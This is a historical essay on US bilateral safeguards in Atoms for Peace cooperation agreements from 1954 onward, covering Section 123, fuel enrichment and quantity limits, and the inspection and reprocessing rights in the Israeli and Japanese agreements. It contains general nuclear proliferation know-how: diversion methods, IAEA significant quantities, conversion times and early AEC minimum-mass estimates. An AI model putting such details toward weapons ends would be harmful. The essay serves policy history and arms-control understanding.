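# Bilateral safeguards in US Atoms for Peace agreements, from 1954 to the present

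## Nuclear material, diversion and the 1954 law

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme, begun in the mid-1950s, that supplied other countries with nuclear reactors, reactor fuel, training and technical information for civilian use. Before a country could receive a reactor or its fuel, it had to sign an agreement for cooperation with the United States, which diplomats now call a "123 agreement" after the section of American law that requires it. The recipient promised to keep what it received out of weapons and gave American officials some right to check that it kept this promise. Bilateral safeguards are checks that a supplier state itself carries out inside a recipient state under an agreement between the two.

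The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nearly all American nuclear work from 1946 to 1975, supplied the material and sent the inspectors. By the end of 1964, according to Willrich's *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (1966), it had shipped nuclear material worth about $117.5 million, and 39 civil agreements were in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took over most of the inspecting during the 1960s. The United States kept some of its own rights in reserve and still negotiates new ones, as in the safeguards agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026.

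### What a recipient could divert

Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 percent is U-238 and about 0.7 percent is U-235. U-235 is the useful isotope for both reactors and bombs because it is fissile, meaning that even a slow neutron can split its nucleus. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The product is low-enriched uranium if that share is below 20 percent and highly enriched uranium if it is 20 percent or more. Bomb designers want highly enriched uranium, usually with far more than 20 percent U-235.

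A recipient of American help could get bomb material as either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Many research reactors, which are small machines that make neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes, ran on highly enriched uranium that could also be used in a weapon. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but every uranium-fuelled reactor makes it as it runs. U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns, over some days, into plutonium-239, which is fissile like U-235. Power reactors, which generate electricity, run on natural or slightly enriched uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb, but they make plutonium in quantity. The Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts was small by later standards, but Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in 1965 that it could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year.

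The plutonium in spent fuel, the used fuel that comes out of a reactor, is mixed with leftover uranium and with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. A country can extract the plutonium only by reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium and uranium from the spent fuel. A country without a reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium, which is why much of the later bargaining was about where spent fuel went.

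Diversion means moving nuclear material or equipment from its declared peaceful use to a military one. A paper by the AEC's international staff, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed in *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), describes two ways to do this at a reactor. The operator can remove fuel that the supplier sent. Or the operator can leave that fuel in place, irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor, and remove it with the plutonium it now contains. The AEC staff called this second method a diversion of neutrons. It is harder for an inspector to detect, because all the American uranium is still in place when he counts it. Plants that fabricate or reprocess fuel pose a different problem, because the material there is loose and easy to carry.

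Today, the significant quantity is the standard measure of how much diverted material would matter. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each type of material into finished metal bomb parts.

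| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, already separated | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxide or similar compounds |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of U-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxide or similar compounds |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3 to 12 months |

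The uranium figures are for U-235 alone. A recipient would therefore need 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent to hold one significant quantity, or nearly two tonnes at 4 percent. The times are estimates for a state that has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs, including its non-nuclear parts.

According to an account quoted in Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, these numbers go back to the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, of 1980, so the officials who wrote the first agreements had no such table. A significant quantity is also more than the minimum needed for a bomb, because it includes an allowance for losses in processing. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Moore points out that adopting the lower figure would roughly double how often inspectors must visit, which is expensive, and he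 thinks this makes any change politically charged. The table therefore gives a sense of scale. By the IAEA's measure, Yankee could produce more than twelve significant quantities of plutonium a year.

### What safeguards can do about it

According to the AEC staff paper, safeguards "detect, rather than prevent, diversion". They can prevent it only indirectly, because a government that expects to be caught and fears the consequences may decide not to try. The paper argues that if detection is very likely, prevention is probably close to total.

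That last step is weak because it holds only if detection leads to consequences that the diverting government minds, and inspectors do not control those consequences. Even according to the paper, how effectively safeguards prevent diversion is ultimately a political question. The IAEA now makes the more modest claim that the risk of early detection should have a significant deterrent effect, which is "essentially non-quantifiable". But if a state has highly enriched uranium metal and needs ten days to shape it into bomb parts, an inspector who comes once a year will most likely discover a diversion after the parts are made.

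Detection was imperfect too. Postwar American studies of arms control had examined how closely inspectors could track the material in another country's plants, and most put the best achievable accuracy at 2 or 3 percent, given a large staff and extensive equipment. At a reactor like Yankee, 2 or 3 percent of a year's plutonium is 2 or 3 kilograms, so measurement alone could miss a significant quantity over three or four years. The AEC staff answered that safeguards were never meant to rely on measurement alone, because seals on equipment and inspectors living at the site could catch a removal directly, regardless of the plant's records. They also admitted that they could not be completely sure without running the plant themselves, and perhaps not even then.

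The AEC had experience tracking nuclear material in its own factories and laboratories. But a domestic system looks for one or two dishonest employees in a plant whose management is on the government's side. Abroad, the concern was that the government itself would divert material, with the help of the plant manager and the whole staff. Methods that would catch a thief might do very little against a national atomic energy authority that kept a second set of books.

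### From secrecy to supply

The United States at first refused to supply anyone. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic nuclear science, but would share knowledge of its industrial uses only once there were effective and enforceable safeguards against destructive use. Willrich traces the American law of 1946 to this declaration.

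The U.S. Congress's *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy* (1946), usually called the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissionable material in the country. Section 5 made it unlawful to export such material or to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing it abroad, and forbade the AEC to distribute it to any foreign government. Section 10 barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

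The refusal could therefore end, and the American government was already working towards that while Congress was still writing the law. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations body on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority should own and operate at least all the critical nuclear facilities in the world. No government would then have held dangerous material to divert. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and it came to nothing. The AEC paper describes what followed as a change in the basic idea of control. Planners now imagined that national operators would run their own plants while an outside organisation checked on them. All later safeguards, bilateral and international, are of this second type and share its disadvantage, which is that the party under suspicion holds the material.

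The United States kept its export ban because no international control was in sight. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and secrecy protected less and less. Eisenhower (1953) acknowledged in *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, that the knowledge several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He also hoped the contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles available for war.

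Eisenhower recommended the plan because it could begin at once, without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating a worldwide system of inspection. This was a real advantage after seven years of deadlock, but it left a gap. The speech addressed theft from the bank, which scientists were to make "essentially immune to surprise seizure", but not how the agency would find out what a borrower did with the uranium after taking it home. Someone would have to work that out before the first shipment, and the speech did not specify who.

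A history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, lists Soviet advances in nuclear weapons and growing commercial competition from Britain and Canada among the motives for the change. American companies wanted a foothold in the world market while they still had a technical lead. The NRC history also quotes a later national security memorandum, which held that the United States had more to gain by associating itself with friendly countries' peaceful nuclear ambitions than by staying aloof, and that one of the gains was slowing the spread of weapons. On that reasoning, safeguards were a condition of American help from the beginning.

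Eisenhower's speech did not mention bilateral agreements either. The United States turned to them because the IAEA did not yet exist. Seaborg told the Joint Committee in 1965 that it had taken nearly four years from the speech to found the agency and another three to write its first safeguards system. Putting that system into operation and extending it to large reactors had taken the four and a half years since. The United States wanted to ship reactors in 1955 and could not wait, so it put its own safeguards into its agreements as "an interim measure", Seaborg said, to launch the programme "without undue delay".

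The intention to hand inspections over to the IAEA looks genuine enough, although it suited Seaborg to describe the bilateral system as temporary from the start because he was asking the committee to support the transfer. From 1956, before the IAEA opened, the agreements included a clause on consulting about such a transfer. Congress had also provided for an international pool of nuclear material in Section 124 of the 1954 law. The first country to sign the transfer papers, Japan, did not do so until September 1963.

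### Section 123 as Congress enacted it

The 1946 Act prohibited what Eisenhower had promised, so Congress had to change the law before the AEC could ship anything. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which became law on 30 August, kept the general ban on private exports of "special nuclear material", the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. However, Section 54 authorised the AEC to distribute this material to another nation under an agreement for cooperation, and Sections 103 and 104 let it license reactor exports on the same condition. These agreements had to meet the requirements of Section 123.

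The section begins by prohibiting cooperation with any nation or regional defence organisation until the three conditions in subsections a, b and c are met.

Subsection a required the AEC to submit the proposed text to the President with its recommendation (the Department of Defense did this for certain military agreements). The text had to state the terms, conditions, duration, nature and scope of the cooperation and include three guaranties by the recipient.

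In the first guaranty, the recipient promised to maintain the "security safeguards and standards" set forth in the agreement. Congress left the negotiators to define these safeguards, so under the text even an agreement with very weak ones met the requirement. The phrase could cover locks, guards and the protection of secrets as easily as the counting of fuel.

In the second guaranty, which concerned use, the recipient promised that no material transferred under the agreement would go into atomic weapons, into research on or development of them, or into "any other military purpose". This ruled out, for instance, fuel for a naval submarine, which the IAEA's present-day comprehensive agreements allow a state to withdraw from safeguards under certain conditions. But the promise covered only material "to be transferred". Read literally, it does not cover plutonium that the recipient makes in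 its own reactor, since the United States never transferred that plutonium, and it does not mention the reactor either. This was a serious omission in a programme meant to spread power reactors, and the agreements filled it with a rule the AEC called pursuit. Under this rule, safeguards follow the material produced from supplied material or equipment, through each later generation of material.

In the third guaranty, the recipient promised not to transfer material or Restricted Data to unauthorised persons or beyond its jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed. Restricted Data was the legal category for secret information on weapons, on producing special nuclear material and on using that material for energy. Without this guaranty, a recipient could have kept its own promise and still given the uranium to a neighbour that had promised nothing.

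Subsection b required the President to approve the agreement and determine in writing that carrying it out "will promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to" the common defence and security, which the Act defines as that of the United States. The agreement therefore had to benefit American security, but it could carry some risk, provided the risk was not unreasonable. Congress did not require the President to find that the United States could verify the recipient's promises, though it is hard to see how he could have judged the risk of a large plutonium-producing reactor without considering this.

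Subsection c required the agreement and the President's determination to be submitted to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of nine senators and nine representatives that oversaw the AEC. Thirty days then had to pass while Congress was in session, not counting days when either house was adjourned for more than three days. The committee did not have to vote and had no veto under the section, but the waiting period gave it time to hold a hearing, object publicly or start a bill. Congress had allowed the committee to waive a thirty-day wait when the AEC added substances to the list of source materials, but Section 123 had no such provision.

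The wait could cause problems when an agreement was about to expire. On 2 April 1965 the AEC submitted a ten-year extension of the agreement with Israel, which was due to expire on 11 April, before the thirty days would end. Seaborg told the committee that Israel had assured the AEC it would continue to treat the material and facilities as subject to the agreement's terms in the meantime. The need for this assurance suggests another gap in the law, because Section 123 required an agreement to state its duration but did not specify whether the guaranties outlived it. Brazil and the United States exchanged diplomatic notes on the same problem, and the Joint Committee printed them in the same volume.

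Section 123 also had some exceptions. Natural uranium counted as "source material", which Section 64 let the AEC distribute abroad either under an agreement or on its own finding that the supply would not be "inimical to the interests of the United States". This exception mattered because a reactor designed for natural uranium makes plutonium from it.

### Guaranties without inspection

Section 123 of the 1954 law required promises from foreign governments but did not mention inspection or inspectors. It contained no right of access, no duty on the recipient to keep records or report, and no penalty for breaking a guaranty.

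Congress was already familiar with inspection, since the same Act gave the AEC an Inspection Division to check whether its contractors, licensees and employees were obeying the law. Section 53 also set fixed conditions for American users of special nuclear material. The United States kept title to the material and could take it back in a war or national emergency, and the AEC could distribute it only on terms that would not let any user build a weapon. On its face, the statute controlled an American university more tightly than a foreign government. Part of the difference is easy to understand, since Congress could legislate for the university but could only ask the foreign government to accept conditions. But Congress could have told the AEC to ask for more, and in 1978 it rewrote Section 123, which governs the cooperation agreements, with a much longer list of requirements.

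An agreement with the three guaranties and no inspectors would have satisfied subsection a, although inspection was arguably implied. The first guaranty presupposes that an agreement will contain safeguards of some sort, and a President could decline to make his finding for an agreement without them. The NRC history gives this reading some support when it describes the 1954 Act as giving the AEC a mandate to safeguard against diversion as well as to promote peaceful uses. That is probably a fair account of how officials understood their job, but their understanding did not change what the law required of a recipient.

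The 1954 law did not require inspection, so the United States negotiated it country by country and reactor by reactor. This let the AEC ask for little when it exported little. The agreements of 1955, which covered research reactors and small amounts of fuel, gave the United States a right to observe the reactor and its fuel from time to time. The agreements of 1956 and after, which anticipated power reactors, gave American inspectors access at all times to all places and data they needed to account for the material. Both sets of agreements rested on the same short list of statutory guaranties. Because inspection rights came from contracts, recipients could also bargain them down or refuse them, and could point out that American law did not require them.

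The AEC's staff seem to have recognized quite early that safeguards would depend mainly on the text of the agreements. Their 1965 paper described a safeguards system as the rights of the inspecting authority and the measures that put those rights into practice, and they wanted to establish the rights first. In 1956, reactors that would make large amounts of plutonium were still several years from operation, so the techniques of inspection could come later if the rights were broad enough.

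## Research reactor agreements from 1955: fuel limits and the return of spent fuel

The United States signed the first of these agreements with Turkey. The two governments initialled the text on 3 May 1955, and *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (Eisenhower, 1955) welcomed it as the first agreement for cooperation under the new Act. Under its main term, given in a White House release, the AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of U-235. Turkey signed on 10 June. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) records at least seventeen more agreements of this kind by 11 August, besides broader ones with Britain, Canada and Belgium.

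Israel signed on 12 July, also for a lease of up to 6 kilograms. Its agreement is a useful example because Israel later amended it several times, which makes it possible to trace what happened to each limit. The text, published by the United Nations as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), has ten short articles and covers only research reactors. Article X defines these as reactors for making neutrons and other radiation for research, medical therapy or training, and excludes power reactors and reactors designed primarily to make plutonium. The article sets no limit on a reactor's power, so only the fuel terms kept the reactors small.

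### Leased fuel and its return

Under Article II, the AEC leased enriched uranium to the Israeli government as initial and replacement fuel for research reactors that Israel, in consultation with the AEC, decided to build. The government could let a university or a company run a reactor if it kept enough control over the fuel to meet its own obligations under the agreement. Because the uranium was leased, the United States still owned it and could ask for it back.

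The fuel could be no more than 20 percent U-235, and the Israeli government could have no more than 6 kilograms of American U-235 in its custody at any time. At 20 percent enrichment, that is 30 kilograms of uranium. Diverting all of it would have given the government 8 percent of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, which is 75 kilograms of U-235. The IAEA now counts uranium at exactly 20 percent as highly enriched, and 6 kilograms is about a quarter of the 25-kilogram significant quantity for that category.

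The 6-kilogram limit was not absolute. Used fuel has to cool for some months before it can be shipped, and a reactor would stand idle if its owner could not load fresh fuel in the meantime. Article II therefore let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supply whatever more it thought necessary to keep the reactor running while used elements were cooling in Israel or fuel was in transit. In *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret 1954 draft, AEC staff estimated that a 1-megawatt pool reactor, whose core sits in a large tank of water, would need about 3 kilograms of U-235 in fuel enriched to 20 percent and would run on it for about 500 days. Its owner would rarely have more than one used core waiting. A 30-megawatt testing reactor would need 5.75 kilograms and use up a core in about 32 days. If each core cooled for four months, nearly four used cores would be on site besides the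 one in the reactor, and the country would hold more than 20 kilograms of U-235. That is only about a third of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, and most of it would be in fuel too radioactive to handle.

Israel had to return used fuel elements to the AEC. Unless the AEC agreed otherwise, Israel could not alter their form or content after taking them out of the reactor, which ruled out reprocessing them in Israel. The article set no deadline for the return, but the cap put some pressure on Israel because used elements still counted as American uranium in its custody. If Israel kept them, it would soon have no room for new ones unless the AEC raised the allowance. The AEC could also compare the returned fuel with what it had sent.

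The requirement to return spent fuel kept very little plutonium from recipient countries. By the staff's estimate, even the 30-megawatt reactor would make only 0.6 grams of plutonium a day on 20 percent fuel, and would need 36 years to make 8 kilograms. The requirement was probably more important as a precedent for the later power agreements, which involved significant quantities of plutonium and required recipients to have their fuel reprocessed in the United States or at a plant it had approved.

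### What Israel promised and what the AEC could see

Article VI makes the recipient mainly responsible for safeguards. Israel agreed to "maintain such safeguards as are necessary" to ensure that the leased uranium was used only for the agreed purpose and kept safely. It made a similar promise about reactor equipment and materials bought in the United States. It also had to record each reactor's power level and burn-up (a measure of how much fuel the reactor has consumed) and report both to the AEC annually.

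Israel agreed to let AEC representatives, on request, "observe from time to time" the condition and use of the leased material and the performance of the reactor that used it. An American visitor could look at the fuel in the pool and watch the reactor run, but Article VI did not entitle him to go through the operating records, take samples or enter other buildings. The AEC also had no right to approve the reactor's design. Because the right to observe was tied to American fuel, it did not cover a reactor that Israel built and fuelled with someone else's help.

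Article VII repeats the guaranties that Section 123 required, which covered only material. Israel also promised not to use transferred "equipment and devices" for weapons or any other military purpose, and Article X counts a research reactor as equipment. On a fair reading, a government would break this promise if it used its own uranium in the American reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. But the agreement had no rule that kept the plutonium under safeguards once the operator took it out of the reactor.

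The agreement ran for five years, to 11 July 1960. When it expired, or at the end of any extension, Israel had to deliver all leased fuel, at its own expense, to a site in the United States that the AEC would choose. Section 123 had left open what would happen after expiry. Article VIII settled this for the fuel but not for the reactor, which Israel would own and keep. Amendments extended the agreement until April 1977, when, according to Keeley, the two governments exchanged notes to continue the safeguards and guaranties.

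### Why 20 percent and why 6 kilograms

In 1954 the National Security Council recommended that the United States help selected countries build small reactors and set aside uranium "of less than weapon quality" for them. The Atomic Energy Commission then found that no official had determined where weapon quality began, so the division that developed its reactors had to draft a proposed threshold.

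The staff could not draw a sharp line between safe and weapon-usable uranium, because U-238 dilutes the U-235 and a bomb needs more uranium as enrichment falls. They put the lowest enrichment that could support an explosion at about 5 percent, assuming an infinite mass of material. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon but could name no definite upper limit. The staff therefore proposed to treat uranium up to 10 percent as safe in any quantity and to restrict the amount above that. They used a rough formula to estimate the smallest quantity of uranium that could yield one kiloton in the type of weapon that needed the least material. The result was 31 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and 2 kilograms for fully enriched uranium. They accepted that someone could in theory build a bomb from the 31 kilograms, but thought it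 would take "the utmost ingenuity".

The staff proposed that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent should count as having no weapons significance only while the total held by any one country stayed within the formula. This is why the agreements pair a percentage with a weight. The formula's 31 kilograms contain 6.2 kilograms of U-235, just above the ceiling of 6 kilograms. The draft does not mention that ceiling, so the match could be a coincidence. Six kilograms would also have covered the largest reactor core the staff considered, at 5.75 kilograms.

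The agreement with Israel counted only uranium that the AEC had transferred toward its limit, whereas the staff had wanted to count all the uranium the country held. A recipient with a second supplier could therefore have stayed within its American limit while holding more than the staff's formula allowed.

A 10 percent enrichment limit would have been simpler and safer, but the AEC chose 20 percent because that was about as low as it could go without making research reactors noticeably worse. American research reactors of the time mostly used fuel enriched to about 93 percent. The staff calculated that a reactor redesigned for 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more U-235 for the same flux (the number of neutrons crossing a given area each second, which determines how useful the reactor is for experiments). At 10 percent it might need two or three times as much, with a matching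 rise in power and a significant rise in cost.

According to the draft, no American reactor yet ran on uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Because most of the uranium would now be U-238, each fuel plate had to hold far more uranium, and cast aluminium alloys containing more than 25 percent uranium had not worked well. The staff believed that a sintered mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium would work, but admitted that testing had been limited.

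Nobody could predict how many reactors foreign countries would want, so the staff looked at the designs and suggested 100 kilograms of U-235 as a reasonable first allocation. They thought this would supply the first cores, and the material in preparation and processing, for three to fifty installations. The figure of three probably comes from critical assemblies, which are test set-ups that sustain a chain reaction at almost no power and which needed an average of about 30 kilograms each. The staff did not expect the allocation to take significant material away from the weapons programme.

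The President approved the 100 kilograms, which included Turkey's 6 kilograms. By August 1955, eighteen countries could claim 6 kilograms each, for a total of 108, which was already more than he had approved.

### Limits that did some of an inspector's work

A 1965 AEC staff paper printed by the U.S. Congress describes these early agreements as "to a degree" a "self-implementing safeguards system". The United States had reduced the problem by offering only help that was "inherently of little or no military significance". Because the AEC shipped the fuel itself, it could keep count of what it had sent and refuse to send more without foreign cooperation. Even if a visitor failed to notice that a whole core was missing, the lost fuel would be far too little for a bomb. The staff considered the limited right to observe entirely adequate for such reactors. The AEC was judging its own work, but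 the claim is plausible given the small quantities of fuel.

In mid-1958 Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, sent the council a progress report by the AEC and the State Department (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). AEC teams had by then inspected the start-up and first operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty, although the report still called inspection "potentially a serious political problem". The United States had 41 agreements in effect, 29 of them for research only, and American companies had built, were building or had contracts for 25 research reactors in sixteen countries.

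The protection depended on the recipient being unable to enrich the uranium further, because most of the work of getting from natural uranium to bomb material is already done at 20 percent enrichment. That was a safe assumption about Turkey or Israel in 1955. The protection also depended on the recipient wanting nothing bigger than a research reactor. The AEC staff acknowledged that the limits had been possible only because nobody yet needed help that required more comprehensive safeguards.

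### Fuel at 90 percent

The exceptions to the fuel limits began with the power agreements of 1956, which allowed American inspectors much wider access. Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands could each receive up to 500 kilograms of U-235 over ten years, including up to 6 kilograms enriched to 90 percent for a materials testing reactor. These reactors bombard samples of fuel and metal with neutrons to test how well they would last in a power reactor, and highly enriched fuel produces an intense neutron flux from a small core. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had supplied much of America's wartime uranium, was allowed 8 kilograms, apparently to show that it had a preferred position.

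In March 1958 the AEC turned the exception into a general policy, which it announced in April. According to the report that Lay circulated, the AEC would supply uranium enriched to as much as 90 percent for both research and materials testing reactors, provided that a single core held no more than 8 kilograms of U-235 and the recipient had accepted the comprehensive safeguards of the power agreements. Countries with only a research agreement could ask to amend it. The AEC wanted to make foreign reactors more efficient and economical. American companies had also found it very hard to make sound fuel elements at 20 percent, which confirmed the weak point in the 1954 draft.

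Denmark, which had only a research agreement, was the first to seek 90 percent enriched fuel, for its DR-2 reactor. It signed an amendment on 26 June 1958 that took effect in September. Austria soon asked for the same. Brazil kept to 20 percent fuel but had its limit raised from 6 to 15 kilograms, well over twice what the 1954 formula would have allowed.

Israel signed its amendment for 90 percent fuel on 20 August 1959, and it came into force in January 1960, the year Israel's American reactor at Nahal Soreq started up. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the richer fuel was important to the reactor's operation. According to the record of a 1975 congressional hearing, pool reactors of this type typically ran on a core of about 6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 to 93 percent. This is about the same weight as the 1955 ceiling, but a bomb designer could use uranium this enriched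 directly.

The news report did not mention new safeguards, but Israel very probably accepted them, since the 1958 policy required it. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1966), by which the IAEA took over the inspections in Israel, supports this. In it the United States suspends its right under Article VI to "apply safeguards" to material and equipment, and the text also covers material produced by their use. The 1955 version of Article VI gave the AEC only a right to observe and did not cover produced material.

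| Ceiling | U-235 | Enrichment | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Israel, 1955 | 6 kg | up to 20% | 8% (24% if counted as highly enriched) |
| Brazil, 1958 | 15 kg | up to 20% | 20% (60% if counted as highly enriched) |
| One core under the 1958 policy | 8 kg | up to 90% | 32% |
| Israel, 1966 | up to 40 kg | over 90% | up to 160% |

The last row comes from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. and Israel Sign Pact Broadening Civilian Use of Atomic Energy*, which reported that the Israeli ceiling had risen from 10 kilograms to 40. By then the ceiling alone no longer ruled out a bomb. By the AEC's 1954 estimate, this had been true much earlier, because an 8-kilogram core held about four times the 2 kilograms of fully enriched uranium that the formula gave for a one-kiloton weapon. A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's 25 kilograms, but the AEC's formula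 assumed a design that a country building its first bomb would have found very hard. A recipient in 1960 would probably have needed an amount between those two figures, and one core may well not have been enough.

The 1958 limit applied to each core, not to everything the country held, so spare elements and used fuel came on top of it. A reactor stops running long before it has consumed all its U-235, and the uranium left in a spent element originally enriched to 90 percent is still highly enriched. The routine return of used fuel therefore mattered more than it had in 1955.

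By the IAEA's present estimates, a government that diverted unused fuel enriched to 90 percent would have needed only weeks to make bomb parts from it, compared with months for fuel enriched to 20 percent. An annual report and an occasional visit could plausibly have revealed a diversion of the 20 percent fuel in time, but would almost certainly have been too late for the 90 percent fuel.

Some protection remained. The AEC staff argued in 1965 that research reactors are so small and simple that an inspector can often see and count the fuel, and that removing a significant amount will often stop the reactor. This argument is good for fuel in the core but poor for spare elements in a storeroom. The richer fuel also made almost no plutonium. The 30-megawatt design produced less than 0.02 grams a day with it, compared with 0.6 grams a day with 20 percent fuel, although even the larger amount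 had never been much of a danger. On the whole, the AEC had replaced a safeguard that worked without inspection with a right to inspect, whose value depended on how it was used.

The 20 percent threshold remained in use after the 1958 policy allowed richer fuel. The current U.S. Code version of Section 123 generally requires a recipient to guarantee that it will not alter uranium enriched above 20 percent, or any irradiated nuclear material, in form or content without prior American approval. The condition on irradiated material is close to what Israel promised about its used fuel in 1955. Denmark, the first country to seek the richer fuel under the 1958 policy, later returned in practice to fuel below 20 percent. In January 1990 its Risø laboratory was applying for American uranium enriched to no more than 19.95 percent for another of its reactors, DR-3.

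## Power reactor agreements from 1956: inspection, design review and reprocessing rights

The 1955 agreements kept a country's American uranium well below the amount it would need for a bomb. This was impossible with power reactors, which need far more fuel. Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands, whose agreements Keeley dates to 21 and 22 June 1956, could each receive 500 kilograms of U-235, or nearly seven significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. The American allocation for foreign reactors started at 100 kilograms and grew to match. *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation in the Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1957), a paper in the proceedings of the American Society of International Law, reports that the total reached 50,000 kilograms in July 1957.

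Plutonium was the larger worry. Yankee's 100 kilograms a year was more than 400 times what the 30-megawatt testing reactor in the AEC's 1954 draft would have made on fuel enriched to 20 percent. A reactor like Yankee could not have run under a fuel limit low enough to rule out a bomb, so the AEC had to let recipients hold dangerous material and find a way to monitor it.

### The rights in the Japanese agreement

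Japan signed a comprehensive agreement on 16 June 1958, after what Lay's progress report calls "protracted negotiations". It replaced Japan's research agreement of 1955 and was to run for ten years. The "World and Japan" Database has the text of the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) and the notes the two governments exchanged.

Japan could buy or lease up to 2,700 kilograms of U-235, minus whatever it returned. It had asked for 7,000, but the Americans thought some of the projects behind that figure, including two nuclear-powered tankers, were not firm enough to count. The fuel could be up to 20 percent U-235, or up to 90 percent for a materials testing reactor with a small core. At any one time Japan could hold only enough uranium to load each agreed reactor, plus what the AEC thought necessary to keep it running while used fuel was cooling, in transit or being reprocessed. This limit would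 have stopped Japan from building up a reserve of fresh fuel, but it did not restrict plutonium.

In 1958 the AEC's policy was to sell power reactor fuel, whereas it had leased research reactor fuel. After a sale, any American claim on the fuel had to come from the agreement, so the United States relied more on Article IX, which lists the safeguards rights, than it had on the 1955 counterpart.

Under Article IX the AEC could review the designs of reactors and other equipment it considered relevant to safeguards. This covered American equipment and any reactor in Japan that was going to use American uranium or moderator (a material such as graphite or heavy water, which slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions). A reviewer could notice, for example, that operators would be able to change the fuel while the reactor was running, and so could remove fuel without shutting it down. He could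 also check whether an inspector would be able to count the fuel in the storage pool. AEC staff listed both features among those that make some power reactors harder to safeguard than others.

The article lets the AEC "review" a design but does not mention a right to reject it. The AEC could still decline to sell fuel for a reactor it disliked. That threat was probably strongest before construction began, when changing the design was cheap.

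The AEC could also require Japan to keep and produce operating records and to send reports. Records would expose a clumsy diversion that left the fuel on hand short of the fuel received. A government that planned to cheat would falsify its records, so their main use was to give inspectors figures to check. The agreement does not specify which records Japan had to keep or how often it had to report.

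The pursuit rule, which is in the same clause as the records, determines how far most of the other rights reach. These rights apply to the uranium that the United States supplied and to any nuclear material that Japan used in, recovered from or produced by using American material, American reactors or equipment that the AEC had designated. If Japan loaded its own natural uranium into an American power reactor, that uranium would come under safeguards once it was in use there, and so would any plutonium made from it. The diversion of neutrons that worried the AEC staff would therefore be a clear breach, provided that somebody found the extra uranium.

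If Japan then made the plutonium into fuel and burned it in a second reactor of its own, the plutonium from that reactor would be covered too. The AEC staff paper that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed in 1965 extends pursuit this far, but the Japanese agreement does not mention later generations of material. The staff's reading depends on treating the later plutonium as "produced as a result of the use of" the original American fuel. That is a natural reading, but a government that wanted to avoid safeguards could reply that the second reactor was Japanese and that the United States had never supplied the plutonium in it.

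Plutonium is much easier to divert once it has been separated, so the agreement with Japan controlled where reprocessing happened. When American fuel needed reprocessing, the AEC could have it done in its own plants or in others it found acceptable. Until then, Japan could not alter the fuel's form or content. Secretly separating plutonium from American fuel would break this clause even if Japan never made a weapon, so the United States would have grounds to act before Japan built one.

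The agreement does not define "acceptable" and leaves the terms of reprocessing for later. In the notes, the governments recorded that the AEC would mainly consider how well safeguards could work at a plant, and would take Japan's costs into account if several plants were suitable. The clause covers only material received from the United States, so the AEC had no say over where Japan reprocessed its own uranium after use in an American reactor, although that uranium was open to inspection. Japan did not have to reprocess anything or send used fuel abroad, so used power reactor fuel could stay in the country for years. This was fairly safe as long as Japan had no reprocessing plant and inspectors kept counting the fuel.

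Reprocessing would eventually give Japan separated plutonium, and Japan could keep as much as its peaceful programme needed. The United States had the first option to buy any surplus at the going American price. Even if it did not buy the surplus, it could block its transfer to another country. The AEC could also order Japan to store plutonium not in current civil use at a facility the AEC designated.

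These clauses address a danger that inspection alone cannot remove. A government could collect plutonium openly, under full safeguards, until it had enough for several bombs, and then expel the inspectors. The clauses are weakened by the agreement's failure to define "need", since a government with plans for plutonium-fuelled reactors could say that it needed tonnes. The storage right is stricter because it depends on present use, and the AEC could in principle have invoked it against plutonium held for a reactor not yet built.

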